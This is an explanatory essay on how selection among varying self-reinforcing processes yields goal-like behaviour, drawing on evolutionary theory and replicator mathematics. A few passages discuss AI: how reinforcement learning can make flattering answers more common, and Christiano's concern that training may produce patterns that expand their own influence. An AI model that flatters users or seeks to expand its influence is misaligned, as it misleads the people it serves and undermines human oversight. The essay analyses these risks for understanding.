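# How selection among self-reinforcing processes produces goal-like behaviour

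## Feedback, purpose and the argument in outline

A self-reinforcing process is one whose output raises its own rate or its likelihood of continuing. Examples include rumours, market panics and the howl of a microphone too near a loudspeaker, all of which engineers call positive feedback loops. A single loop has no goal, but according to an argument that came from evolutionary biology and had reached the debate about AI risk by 2019, many loops together can produce something resembling a purpose. If the loops differ, something preserves their differences over time, and a few of those differences help a loop last or spread, then the loops that remain after a while will have features suited to lasting and spreading. An observer who saw only the remaining loops could easily take them for things that were trying to survive.

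The idea is relevant to AI because developers make AI models by generating very large numbers of outputs and strengthening whatever produced the ones that score well. Users and companies then copy some of the results and drop others.

### Feedback with and without a target

In microphone feedback, a loudspeaker plays a sound, the microphone picks some of it up, the amplifier strengthens it and the loudspeaker plays it again. Whether the sound grows or fades depends on the loop's gain, the factor by which each trip round the loop multiplies the signal. At a gain of 0.9, a cough in the room shrinks to about half a per cent of its original strength after fifty trips. At 1.1, it grows more than a hundredfold over the same number of trips and keeps growing until the amplifier reaches its maximum output. The resulting howl settles on a pitch, roughly the frequency that the room and equipment together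 amplify most, but nothing in the loop compares that pitch with a desired one.

People can also be links in a feedback loop. *The laureates explained the central role of banks in financial crises* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2022) describes the 1983 model of bank runs by the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig. A bank makes long-term loans with money that its depositors can withdraw at any time. If a rumour spreads that more depositors are about to withdraw than the bank can pay, every depositor has a reason to hurry, whether or not the rumour is true. To pay them, the bank calls in loans early and sells assets at a loss, which may ruin it. Such runs were a large part of why the number of American banks halved in three years during the Great Depression. Each depositor is trying to save their own money, but the run itself has no purpose and no way to get around an obstacle.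 If a government guarantees deposits, people no longer need to rush to the bank, so a run doesn't start.

Negative feedback works against a change instead of adding to it. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a setting, turns the heating on when the room is too cold and turns it off when the room reaches the set temperature. If someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer. The thermostat responds to an error, which is the difference between the room's temperature and the setting.

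Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, used that dependence on error to defend purpose as a scientific concept. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. A torpedo that homes on its target meets this definition, but a clock does not, because it runs in an orderly way towards no final condition. They argued that behaviour directed to a goal needs signals from the goal at some point to direct it, whereas positive feedback "adds to the input signals, it does not correct them". They also described how corrective feedback can become amplifying. A machine that steers towards a moving light may overshoot, receive a stronger signal to turn back, overshoot further the other way, and swing more and more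 widely until it misses the light altogether.

Their definition is loose, as they admitted, since "may be interpreted" leaves much to the interpreter's judgement. But it shows that, if amplification never corrects itself, the argument about loops has to explain what else could produce the appearance of an aim in a population of them.

### Natural selection

For living things, biologists have a well-tested candidate, natural selection. In the fourth chapter of *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin defined it as the "preservation of favourable variations and the rejection of injurious variations". His first illustration is a pack of wolves in a country where deer, their fastest prey, have become more common in the season when food is scarcest. The swiftest and slimmest wolves catch more deer and are more likely to survive. Their cubs tend to inherit their build, so the next generation is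 a little faster on average, and the process repeats. The wolves get faster over the generations without any wolf intending it. The geneticist Richard Lewontin pointed out in *The Units of Selection* (1970) that the same reasoning applies to any entities that vary, reproduce and pass on their differences, not just to single organisms.

Another of Darwin's examples is closer to the cases discussed later. Some flowers secrete a little nectar, and the insects that come for it carry pollen from flower to flower. The flowers with the most nectar get the most visits, cross most often and leave the most seedlings, so nectar increases over the generations. The insects cause this increase by choosing which flowers to visit, though they are only looking for food. Darwin saw the same pattern in people who keep their best dogs with no thought of changing the breed, and he called this unconscious selection.

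He also described the limits of selection. It "can do nothing" until useful variations appear, and it does not act on variations that neither help nor harm, so these fluctuate. It also cannot alter one species purely for the good of another. A flower feeds bees only because feeding them spreads its pollen, and if another way of attracting bees worked just as reliably and used fewer resources, selection would favour it.

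### Language models and reinforcement learning

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often many billions of them. Developers start with random weights and run the model over an enormous body of text. At each point, a training program adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability the model gives to the piece of text that actually came next. To write something, software picks a next piece according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A chatbot is a language model trained further to continue conversations helpfully. If the software also carries out commands in the model's text, such as a web search, people call the model and software together an agent.

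Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training that makes some outputs more likely than others. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a grader gives each one a score, called the reward. The grader may be a person, a second model that imitates people's judgements, or a program that checks whether a piece of code works. In a common version of the method, the training program then shifts the weights so that answers scoring above the group's average become more likely and those scoring below it less likely. If flattering answers score slightly higher than blunt ones, flattery becomes more common in the next batch, even if nobody asked for it, and the grader then has more of it to reward. The reward is a number in the training program, and the model need not represent or desire it. Training produces a policy, the rule by which the model turns situations into text or actions.

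### A population of headlines

An invented example shows every part of the argument and is simpler than any real model. A thousand small news sites each run a bot that adds headlines to stories. Every hour, each bot posts a story, looks at two headlines that other bots posted in the previous hour, and copies the wording of whichever drew more clicks.

If a headline has only one wording, the result is just a feedback loop. Readers click on the headline, the bots repost it, more readers see it and some of them click. The traffic may grow enormously, but the wording stays the same.

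Now suppose ten of the thousand bots begin with a different pattern, "Nobody expected what the council did next", which always draws more clicks than the plain announcement of the council's decision. A bot fails to pick it up only when both headlines it looks at are plain. On average, the new pattern's share therefore goes from 1 per cent to 2, then to just under 4, and passes 90 per cent in the eighth hour. Suppose the bots also make occasional copying errors. Most errors reduce clicks and disappear, but a few increase clicks and spread, and later errors build on those. After some weeks, the typical headline leaves out the very fact a reader would need to decide whether the story is worth reading, because headlines that included it drew fewer clicks.

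No bot wants any of this, as its code just compares two numbers and copies. In Darwin's terms, the readers are like the insects, and the programmer who chose clicks as the measure is like the dog keepers.

If the site owners then ban the words "nobody expected", accidental variants that were already circulating in small numbers, such as "few expected" or "no one saw it coming", no longer have a strong competitor and replace the banned phrase within a day or so. To an outsider, the headlines might seem to have found a way round the ban. Bank runs in Diamond and Dybvig's model don't adapt to deposit insurance in this way because the model contains only one kind of rumour. If thousands of rumours had been circulating, and people had passed on the ones that still alarmed them, a rumour that the insurance fund was empty might have spread widely.

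### The argument in six steps

1. Some processes reinforce themselves.
2. These processes come in variants, versions that differ in ways that can pass from one occasion to the next.
3. Something retains the variants, whether by copying, by memory or by their mere survival.
4. Some variants persist or spread better than others because of their features.
5. Features that serve persistence therefore accumulate.
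6. The result behaves as if persistence were its aim.

Steps 1 and 2 are usually easy to satisfy, since amplifying loops are common and things that exist in large numbers are rarely identical. Step 3 is harder to apply outside biology. Genes are copied very accurately, and it is unclear how much less accurate retention can be before the theory stops applying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* treats it as an open question whether the theory covers the spread of cultural variations, and it also reports a view that similarity across generations is enough, without exact copying. Reinforcement learning raises a different difficulty. It adjusts a single set of weights, with no population of competing models that reproduce, so anyone who applies steps 2 and 3 to it has to explain what the variants are.

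The word "because" matters in step 4, since a pattern's becoming common does not prove that its features made it so. A headline can spread because a very large site happened to use it first. Biologists call chance changes in frequency "drift", and philosophers still argue about how to separate drift from selection.

Step 5 needs more than one round of sorting, because sorting a fixed stock of headlines once yields only the best of that stock. For features to build on one another, new variants must keep appearing, and retention must be good enough for one round's gains to last into the next.

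Step 6 draws the most disagreement, partly because it has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, a population shifts towards whatever lasts, and an observer can predict the shift by pretending that lasting is the goal. The headlines support this reading. But no headline is purposeful by the standard of Rosenblueth and colleagues, because a string of words cannot detect an error and correct for it. On the strong reading, selection produces individual things that do detect and correct their own errors. Wolves show that it can, since a wolf changes direction when the deer it is chasing does. But evidence for the weak reading does not establish the strong one, which most of the alarming conclusions about AI depend on.

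### From Darwin to the AI debate

In 1960 Donald Campbell, an American psychologist writing about creative thought, gave the general form of the idea its best-known name, blind variation and selective retention. "Blind" means that the variants arise without foresight of which will work. Campbell thought that this kind of trial and error lies behind discovery as well as evolution. Gary Cziko, in *Without Miracles*, quotes his claim that the process is "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge". Principia Cybernetica Web's *Blind Variation and Selective Retention* notes that Campbell applied the phrase only to knowledge, and extends it to change of any sort. Campbell later also went beyond knowledge. In *Variations in Variation and Selection* (2003), he and Bickhard recommended this form of explanation wherever one thing fits another, even far outside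 biology.

Cziko also saw a danger in so general a claim, because some versions of it are true by definition and no observation could count against them. Step 5 has the same weakness if "features that serve persistence" means only "features of whatever persisted". Naming the features beforehand avoids this problem. For example, the prediction that headlines that withhold the key fact will displace headlines that reveal it could turn out to be wrong.

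In *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Richard Dawkins (1976) moved attention from organisms to whatever gets copied. He proposed that tunes, ideas and catch-phrases, which he named memes, spread from brain to brain by imitation much as genes pass from body to body. Genes and memes are both replicators, his term for anything that gets copied. He later called a replicator active if it influences its own chance of being copied. The wording of a headline is an active replicator, whereas the bot that posts it is closer to what Dawkins called a vehicle.

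In the AI debate, the idea is most closely associated with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. His *What failure looks like* (2019) compared machine-learning training to competitive economies and natural ecosystems, and warned that it could produce patterns that act to expand their own influence. Christiano did not claim that the concern was new, and he wrote "I don't know" about how often training would come across such patterns. He thought the problem would arise whether the trial and error took place inside a single computer or across a whole economy, with engineers adjusting an automated company until it performed better.

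## What a loop needs before selection can act on it

To decide whether selection acts on rumours, headlines or anything else outside biology, most writers start from three principles that Lewontin set out in 1970:

1. Individuals in a population differ in their form, physiology or behaviour.
2. The different types survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
3. There is "a correlation between parents and offspring" in how much each contributes to future generations, so fitness is heritable.

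A population will evolve as long as all three conditions hold. Lewontin did not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so traits could be passed on through culture as well as genes. He also did not require competition for scarce resources. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster will make up a growing share of the total, even though it takes nothing from the other.

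Lewontin later reworded the third principle to require only that offspring resemble their parents. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, explains why that is enough. If tall people have more children than short people, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller on average. This happens even if height then stops affecting how many children people have, in which case fitness is not heritable.

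Godfrey-Smith also requires the variation to cause the differences in reproduction. Suppose the bots posting "Nobody expected" headlines also happen to add photographs, and readers click because of the photographs. The wording would spread even though it gave no advantage, and selection would be acting on the photographs.

A self-reinforcing process can meet these conditions if one instance of it can start another. For a rumour, the individuals are the versions in circulation, and a version reproduces when someone who hears it starts telling it too. Heredity means the new version resembles the one it came from more than it resembles the other versions. Because Godfrey-Smith's standard is comparative, even poor copying can allow some selection.

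### Loops with something missing

A forest fire feeds itself and also multiplies, because its sparks start new fires downwind. Some fires burn hotter than others and throw more sparks. But the heat of a new fire depends on the wood, slope and wind where the spark lands, and hardly at all on the fire the spark came from. So the fires don't get better at burning, even after a month of spreading through the forest.

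Lewontin's principles concern populations, so they don't apply to a single panic that affects the whole banking system at once. Such a panic can deepen or subside, but there is no other panic for it to compete with.

Retention can fail too. Suppose the programmer of the thousand headline bots restores their original wordings every midnight. The pattern that draws more clicks still takes over during the day, but at midnight it drops back to its original share, and any copying errors that had improved on it disappear. The bots therefore never reach the headlines that took weeks of small changes to develop.

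Sometimes the variants last but their differences don't affect how well they spread, as when people tell the same rumour in two accents. The shares of the two versions then change only by chance. In other cases copying works but nothing supplies new variants. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, give the example of most computer viruses. They treat Lewontin's conditions as a minimum that real processes satisfy to varying degrees, and call such viruses a marginal case of natural selection.

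Even when variation, heredity and fitness differences are all present, the proportions of each type in a population can stay the same. Godfrey-Smith gives an example with six individuals, three short and three tall, who reproduce without partners. Five of them have one child each, of their own height. The sixth, who is tall, has seven children, four tall and three short. Tall parents have more children on average, and their children are taller on average, yet the new generation contains six of each height, because the parent with the most children passed on height least reliably. Rumours could easily behave like this, if the version people repeat most is also the one they garble most.

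### Amplification, sorting and cumulative selection

People use "selection" for several processes that differ greatly in what they can produce. Amplification makes more of one thing, as when a feedback howl gets louder or a bank run draws in more depositors. Sorting changes the mix of variants, because weak ones disappear and strong ones remain. In cumulative selection, the surviving variants also keep giving rise to new ones, so one improvement can build on another.

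Repeated sorting differs from cumulative selection, though the two are easy to confuse. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Karen Neander. Someone pours beads of mixed sizes into a cylinder fitted with finer and finer meshes, and only the smallest beads reach the bottom. The process has many stages, but the last mesh alone would have given the same result.

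To measure what accumulation adds, Arthur adapts an example from Dawkins. A lock has 23 wheels, each with 26 letters, and opens on METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. A person who spins every wheel once a second, and starts afresh after each failure, will need about 10^25 years on average. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the lock opens in about ten minutes, even when the wheels have to come right in a fixed order. For a lock with L wheels of b letters, where p is the chance that one spin puts a given wheel right, the average number of spins is:

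- starting afresh each time: b^L
- keeping correct letters, in a fixed order: L/p − (L − 1)
- keeping correct letters, in any order: about (ln L + 0.58)/p

With 23 wheels and p equal to 1/26, the last formula gives about a minute and a half.

Adding people hardly helps if every guess starts from scratch. Arthur calculates that a billion random guesses can be expected to find a phrase of about six letters. A billion people making a billion guesses each would find one of about twelve. Sorting has the same weakness, because a feature that needs twenty parts to be right at once is very unlikely to turn up in a fixed stock of a thousand loops. Complex adaptations are features of this kind, so they need cumulative selection.

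The lock is an easy case because each correct letter helps even before the others are in place. Arthur compares the harder case to the game of turning HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time, through HEAL, TEAL, TELL and TALL, where every step has to be a real word. Sometimes no such path exists. If a style of headline drew more clicks only when five changes were all present, small copying errors would probably never produce it.

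Accumulation also fails when successes are lost too quickly. If correct letters revert faster than a certain rate, which Arthur calls the error threshold, the search becomes no better than guessing. How accurate retention must be therefore depends on what selection is supposed to explain. One variant can gain on another if offspring merely resemble their parents more than they resemble strangers. Building something out of many parts requires more accurate retention, because each gain has to last until the next one arrives.

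### Survival without offspring

Copying is the obvious way to make gains last, but some biologists and philosophers think survival alone can too. In *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages*, Bouchard (2008) proposed assessing fitness by how long lineages persist. He was thinking of clonal plants, colonial organisms and ecosystems, for which counting offspring works badly.

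The biologist W. Ford Doolittle has defended an even more minimal form of selection. His simplest case, which Arthur quotes, is a shrinking population whose members neither reproduce nor compete. The sturdier ones become a larger share because the others disappear sooner. Doolittle wanted to make the Gaia hypothesis respectable. This is the hypothesis that life and its environment together form a system that regulates conditions on Earth. Dawkins had objected that there is only one Gaia and it has no daughter planets.

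*Chemostat model for evolution by persistence* makes a similar case for clades, each made up of an ancestral species and all its descendants. Clades don't have offspring, but they differ in traits that affect how long they last, such as how many species they contain and how widely those species are spread.

*Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?* (Arthur and Wilkinson, 2026) distinguishes selection by survival from sequential selection. In the first, many systems exist and the fragile ones disappear. In the second, a single system collapses out of one unstable state after another until it reaches one that lasts. A market that crashes under one set of trading habits and restarts under another would be an example of sequential selection.

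Part of the dispute is about words. Godfrey-Smith considers a population in which a disease kills one type faster than another and nobody reproduces. He is inclined to see this culling as one part of natural selection, insufficient by itself, but sees little to gain from arguing over the smallest part that deserves the name. A more substantial question is what survival alone can produce, and here simple arithmetic supports the critics.

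Bourrat (2013), in *From survivors to replicators*, simulated 5,000 entities, each with its own fixed chance, between 0 and 99 per cent, of surviving any one round. On those figures, about 400 should remain after ten rounds, and the average chance of surviving the next round should have risen from about 50 per cent to about 90. But no new entities replace those that die, so the variation shrinks along with the population, and both soon disappear. This is why most critics think survival alone cannot produce complex adaptations.

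### From survivors to replicators

Bourrat then added reproduction in stages. In the next simulation, one entity could produce offspring, but its offspring were sterile, and the population still died out, though later. When up to a fifth of an entity's offspring could inherit the ability to reproduce, the population recovered and kept its size. But the entities with the highest survival rate levelled off at about 5 per cent of the population, because each new entity's survival rate was random. Forest fires likewise pass on the ability to spread but not how well they spread. Once offspring inherited their parent's survival rate, the entities with the highest rate quickly took over.

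In two much longer simulations, inheritance itself could mutate. In one, the mutations changed how reliably parents passed on the ability to reproduce. Half of the mutations made inheritance less reliable, but lines with more reliable inheritance left more descendants that could reproduce. After about 100,000 rounds, nearly every member of the population could reproduce. In the other, the mutations changed how faithfully offspring inherited their parents' survival rate. The average survival rate rose only from 0.5 to 0.575 over the first 130,000 rounds. Then inheritance became almost perfect, and the average rose rapidly to the maximum.

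Bourrat concludes that accurate copying can result from selection and does not have to come before it. His simulations are good evidence that selection can improve poor copying, but weaker evidence about how copying begins, because he put the first reproducer in by hand and gave it the best settings the model allowed.

Thomas, Hamant and colleagues (2026) discuss tumours, films of microbes, ecosystems and the chemistry before life in *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*. In such systems, arrangements of parts form, last for a while and fall apart, so the more durable ones make up more of what exists at any time. They call this selection for function, a term from earlier work by Wong and colleagues, and present it as a way of describing familiar processes rather than as a new process. They accept the critics' main point that differences in persistence cannot lead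 to cumulative change "unless variation is continually replenished". They suggest that systems could replenish it by branching or splitting, by repeatedly clumping together and dispersing, or by reassembling themselves at random.

### Renewal that keeps what worked

Some of these ways of renewing variation work better than others. If a system falls apart completely and its parts recombine at random, durable arrangements will still be common, but none will build on the one before. Gains can accumulate only if renewal changes part of a working arrangement and leaves most of it in place.

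Selection can be cumulative in something that grows but does not reproduce. Pando is an aspen grove of about 40 hectares in which every trunk is a shoot of the same plant. Old trunks die, and new ones come up within 30 or 40 metres of a living one, so a stand on good soil can replace its losses and become denser. Arthur points out that if new shoots could appear anywhere, they would reach the good soil only by luck, and the trees there would not become steadily denser. In his general account, a single entity undergoes cumulative selection, even without rivals or offspring, if its features vary randomly, some of its states last longer than others, and the variation stays below the error threshold.

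By that standard, even a single panic could undergo selection if it went on long enough to take different forms and some of those forms lasted longer than others. Thomas and colleagues, however, apply their framework only where several arrangements exist side by side, and they exclude one-off systems such as the biosphere.

Repair and recruitment can renew the variation in social processes. An online group that outlives its rivals loses members, recruits others and repairs its rules after quarrels. A repair adds variation only if it changes the rule, even slightly. If the new rule helps the group last, it will probably still be in force when the next change comes.

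Arthur also counts the training of neural networks, such as language models, as cumulative selection on their weights. The weights change a lot while the network's errors are large and only a little once they are small, so good settings last longer than bad ones. If he is right, it doesn't matter that training has no population of competing models. But training poorly fits the requirement that variation be random. Each adjustment uses a random sample of the training data, but its direction is calculated to reduce the error. Arthur himself denies that people learn French by cumulative selection, because they don't talk random gibberish until someone replies. The same reasoning counts against training, since its adjustments are calculated. Godfrey-Smith does not require variation to be random, though he accepts that selection may explain less of the result when it isn't.

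Zhang and Li (2025) argue in *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection* that complex adaptations in living things require parents and offspring. They criticise a thought experiment by the philosopher Mathieu Charbonneau, in which a researcher makes bacteria that cannot reproduce, exposes them to a poison and records the proportions of the surviving types in a spreadsheet. The researcher then synthesises a new batch in those proportions and repeats the procedure. Eventually the most resistant type dominates, although no bacterium has a parent.

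Zhang and Li reply that the researcher is doing the work, as if hidden helpers were moving a swimmer's limbs. That is a good reason not to say that the bacteria themselves can evolve, but it matters less if we only want to predict which bacteria will be common. The experiment is also limited because, with a perfectly accurate spreadsheet, it can only sort the types that were there at the start. For a better type to appear, the synthesis would have to make occasional mistakes, and the spreadsheet would have to record the successful ones.

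Reinforcement learning has a similar structure, with the weights in place of the spreadsheet, so no answer is the parent of another. Zhang and Li limit their conclusion to biology and leave open whether cultural evolution needs lineages.

### Four questions for any loop

1. What varies? There have to be different versions of the process, or different states of a single one.
2. What carries the variation forward? It may be copying, a record or plain survival, but it has to preserve the differences as well as the process.
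3. What makes one variant last longer or spread further than another? The answer should name a feature that has this effect.
4. Does the cycle repeat, with new variants arising from the ones that lasted?

The feedback howl of a loudspeaker meets most of these requirements. A cough into the microphone contains many frequencies, the loop returns each of them at the same pitch, and the ones with the highest gain grow fastest. But the winning pitch doesn't produce new ones that might outgrow it, so the sorting happens only once.

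A chain letter that people retype by hand can meet all four requirements. Typists omit some words and add others, and the next typist works from the altered wording. A threat of bad luck may persuade more people to send the letter on, and later typists then make their changes to the copies they received. If people forward exact electronic copies, the letter may travel much faster, but only the versions already in circulation can compete.

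## The mathematics of competing loops

When two versions of a chain letter circulate at once, the version that produces more copies per letter than the average gains share, and the larger its advantage, the faster it gains. The replicator equation describes this process. Its predictions depend heavily on whether a variant's fitness changes as the variant becomes more common, as it often does in self-reinforcing processes.

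### Shares and average fitness

Suppose that copying happens in rounds, and write:

- N_i for the number of copies of variant i, and N for the number of copies of all variants together
- x_i = N_i/N for the share of variant i
- w_i for its fitness, here the average number of copies that one copy leaves in the next round, counting itself if it survives
- w̄ = x_1w_1 + x_2w_2 + … for the average fitness of the population

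The next round contains w_iN_i copies of variant i and w̄N copies altogether, so the variant's new share is x_iw_i/w̄. Subtracting the old share gives the change:

Δx_i = x_i(w_i − w̄)/w̄

If copying goes on continuously, let f_i be the growth rate per copy, so that dN_i/dt = f_iN_i, and let f̄ be the average of these rates. Differentiating N_i/N then gives the usual form of the replicator equation:

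dx_i/dt = x_i(f_i − f̄)

The relative growth rate of a variant's share equals the variant's fitness minus the average fitness. Schuster and Stadler (2007) derive this equation in *Early Replicons* for molecules that copy themselves in a tank, with raw material flowing in and the mixture flowing out. The outflow removes the same fraction of every type, so it cancels from the equation for the shares.

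Suppose a catchy wording has only a small advantage in a network of headline bots. It starts at a 1 per cent share, and each round the bots make an average of 1.10 copies of it for each existing copy, against 1.00 for the plain wording. The ratio of catchy to plain headlines therefore starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by 1.10 each round. The two wordings draw level when 1.10^t = 99, so t = ln 99/ln 1.10, or about 48 rounds. The catchy wording reaches 99 per cent after another 48 rounds. Its share rises by only a tenth of a percentage point in the first round, but by 2.4 points a round near the halfway mark. An observer would see almost no change for a long time and then a rapid change, even though the advantage stayed the same.

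The original thousand bots changed much faster because each compared two headlines. When the better pattern had share x, each copy of it left 2 − x copies on average and each plain copy left 1 − x. The difference was always one copy, so eight hours were enough.

Shares don't measure the size of the whole population. If readers lose interest in news and the two wordings leave 0.55 and 0.50 copies instead of 1.10 and 1.00, the catchy one still takes over at the same rate while the network dies out.

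### Separating selection from transmission

The quantity of interest is often a population average, such as the average length of headlines or how much information they withhold. Copying may itself change such a trait. In the early 1970s the American geneticist George Price found an equation that separates this change from the effect of selection.

Let z_i be the value of the trait in variant i, and let d_i be the average difference between the trait in its new copies and the trait in the original. Copies descended from variant i make up a fraction x_iw_i/w̄ of the next round, and their average trait is z_i + d_i. Adding these up over all variants and subtracting the old average z̄ gives the Price equation:

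Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wd)/w̄

Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait, x_1w_1z_1 + x_2w_2z_2 + … − w̄z̄. It is positive when copies with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, so the first term measures selection. E(wd) is the average of w_id_i, weighted by each variant's share, and the second term measures changes during transmission.

The first round of the headline example is an easy check. Let z be 1 for the catchy wording and 0 for the plain one, so z̄ is the catchy wording's share. Average fitness is 0.01 × 1.10 + 0.99 × 1.00 = 1.001. The covariance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.00099, and dividing by 1.001 gives 0.000989. With perfect copying the transmission term is zero, so the share should rise from 1 per cent to 1.0989 per cent. The replicator equation gives the same figure, 0.011/1.001.

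The Price equation is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any set of numbers and cannot show that a trait caused the difference in copying. When a wording is copied more than average, its covariance with copying is positive even if the accompanying photographs attract the clicks. The covariance is also positive if the wording spreads by luck, provided w_i is the number of copies actually made in one round.

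In a well-known special case, the trait is fitness itself. If each variant's fitness is fixed and copying is accurate, average fitness rises in each round by Var(w)/w̄, where Var(w) is the variance of fitness and w̄ is its average. A variance cannot be negative, so the average never falls. This result is probably the main source of the idea that selection improves things, but it depends on both conditions.

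### Copying errors

Suppose a fraction u of the copies of the catchy wording come out garbled, and a garbled headline does no better than a plain one. Each catchy headline now leaves 1.10(1 − u) catchy headlines. While the catchy wording is rare, average fitness is close to 1.00, so the wording spreads only if 1.10(1 − u) is greater than 1, which requires u to be below 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

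With 5 per cent of copies garbled and a starting share of 1 per cent, the selection term adds about 0.099 percentage points in the first round and the transmission term removes about 0.055. The wording still spreads, but it never takes over. As it becomes common, average fitness rises and its advantage over the average shrinks, while the rate of garbling stays the same. Its share settles at 1 − 11u, where u is the fraction of copies garbled. That is 45 per cent here, and would be 89 per cent if only 1 per cent of copies were garbled.

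The German chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the general case in 1971, for molecules made of many units. Let σ be the fitness of the best variant divided by the average fitness of the rest, let L be the number of units that must all be right, and let e be the chance of error in each unit. A copy is perfect with probability (1 − e)^L, so the best variant persists only if

σ(1 − e)^L > 1, or roughly L < ln σ/e

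The error threshold is the maximum length of text that selection can maintain despite copying errors. If 1 per cent of words are miscopied, a text with a 10 per cent advantage over its competitors can be maintained up to about 9 words, one with a twofold advantage up to about 69, and one with a tenfold advantage up to about 230. Accuracy matters more than advantage, since halving the error rate doubles the maximum length.

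Schuster and Stadler apply the limit to the origin of life. Without an enzyme, RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, can hardly copy itself with better than 99 per cent accuracy per unit. The limit would then keep chains shorter than about 100 units, too short to carry instructions for more accurate copying machinery. Modern RNA viruses fit the rule fairly well. Their genomes range from 4,200 to 13,600 units, but they make about 0.76 errors per genome copy, so viruses with longer genomes make fewer errors per unit.

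Eigen's formula assumes that all imperfect copies are about equally bad. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* points out that most of the literature on the threshold considers only this case, and that whether a threshold exists, and where, depends on how fitness varies among the imperfect copies. If a headline with one wrong word is nearly as catchy as the original, the population may drift away from the exact wording gradually, with no sharp threshold.

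*Quasispecies Made Simple* describes crossing the error threshold as the replacement of the fittest type by less fit types that suffer less from errors, not as extinction. Suppose one wording leaves 1.10 copies per round but bots garble 12 per cent of them, while a shorter wording leaves 1.05 and bots garble only 2 per cent. The longer wording leaves 0.97 intact copies per round and the shorter one 1.03, so the shorter one displaces it. If bots copied both wordings more accurately, the result could reverse without any change in what readers like.

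### Three growth laws

The fitness of each wording has so far been a fixed number. But in a self-reinforcing process, the strength of the feedback may depend on how large the process already is. A simple way to include this is the growth law

dN_i/dt = k_iN_i^q

where k_i is a constant for each variant and q is the same for all of them. Growth per copy is k_iN_i^(q − 1). It falls as the variant becomes common if q is less than 1, stays constant if q equals 1, and rises if q is greater than 1. In an unlimited population with q = 1, every doubling takes equally long. With q = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and with q = 1/2 it takes about 1.4 times as long.

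Eigen and the Austrian chemist Peter Schuster studied rising growth in the 1970s, and in 1991 the Hungarian biologist Eörs Szathmáry described how the different growth laws affect selection. In *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*, Karev and Koonin (2013) list the outcomes as "survival of everybody" for q below 1, survival of the fittest for q equal to 1, and "survival of the common" for q above 1.

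Suppose two variants have k values of 1 and 1.5, and the total population is constant, so growth per copy depends only on a variant's share. The better variant starts at 1 per cent of the population.

| Growth law | Growth per copy | What happens to the better variant |
|---|---|---|
| q = 1/2 | k divided by the square root of the share | Settles at 69 per cent |
| q = 1 | k | Approaches 100 per cent |
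| q = 2 | k times the share | Disappears |

The two variants grow at the same rate per copy when their shares are proportional to k^(1/(1 − q)). For q = 1/2, the shares are proportional to k², a ratio of 2.25 to 1. This mixture is stable because a variant that drops below its balancing share grows faster than the other and recovers. For q = 2, the shares are proportional to 1/k, so the better variant has 40 per cent. This mixture is unstable because a variant that rises above its balancing share grows faster than the other and increases its share further.

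### When everything coexists, and when it doesn't

The standard chemical example of falling growth is a short strand of DNA or a similar molecule that acts as a template for its own copies. A new copy tends to stick to its template, and the pair cannot act as a template until it separates. *Adaptive Dynamics of Parabolic Replicators* (Meszéna and Szathmáry, 2001) shows how this leads to q = 1/2. If A is the concentration of single strands, and pairing is fast compared with copying, the concentration of pairs is proportional to A². When strands are plentiful, nearly all of them are in pairs, so the total concentration M is also roughly proportional to A². Only single strands act as templates, so growth is proportional to A, and therefore roughly to the square root of M.

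Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1997), in *From Replicators to Reproducers*, thought that the first molecules to copy themselves from templates would have multiplied in this slower way. If so, selection among them was weak. In the same year, Varga and Szathmáry proved that all competing types survive under this law when the total concentration is held constant.

That result depends on each variant limiting itself more than it limits others. Meszéna and Szathmáry also consider strands that pair with any other strand at random. Crowding then slows all types equally, so being rare brings no advantage and the fitter type takes over as usual. Similarly, if readers tire of a particular phrase in headlines, rarer phrases would benefit, but if they tire of sensational headlines in general, the most effective one can still displace the others.

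Even with self-limitation, coexistence has limits. In the simple formula with q below 1, growth per copy becomes infinite as a variant approaches extinction, so no variant can die out. Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026), in *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*, regard this as an artefact. In their model, which explicitly follows the pairing and separation of strands, a rare variant has few partners to pair with and grows at a finite rate that depends on the variant. It dies out if that rate is below the growth rate that the established community sustains. With ten variants, lowering the total concentration eliminates them one by one, starting with the one that grows slowest when rare, until only one remains.

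They also let one of the ten types, of middling speed, grow without this self-limitation. At the resource level they used, it permanently excluded the four slower types. The five faster types could coexist with it, but any further rise in total concentration went entirely to the unlimited type. At most one such type can persist in equilibrium. A single loop that doesn't slow itself down can therefore dominate loops that do, even if some of them copy faster.

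### How self-reinforcement can block improvement

The mixture at q = 2 is unstable, so the better variant takes over only if its share starts above 40 per cent. At a 30 per cent share, its growth per copy is 0.45 against its rival's 0.70, so its share falls. At 50 per cent, its growth per copy is 0.75 against 0.50, so its share rises.

More generally, a newcomer with r times the growth constant of an established variant needs a starting share above 1/(1 + r). A newcomer at 1 per cent would need a growth constant more than 99 times as large. New variants usually start far below 1 per cent, so under this law selection preserves whatever became common first, and improvements that would spread easily at q = 1 disappear.

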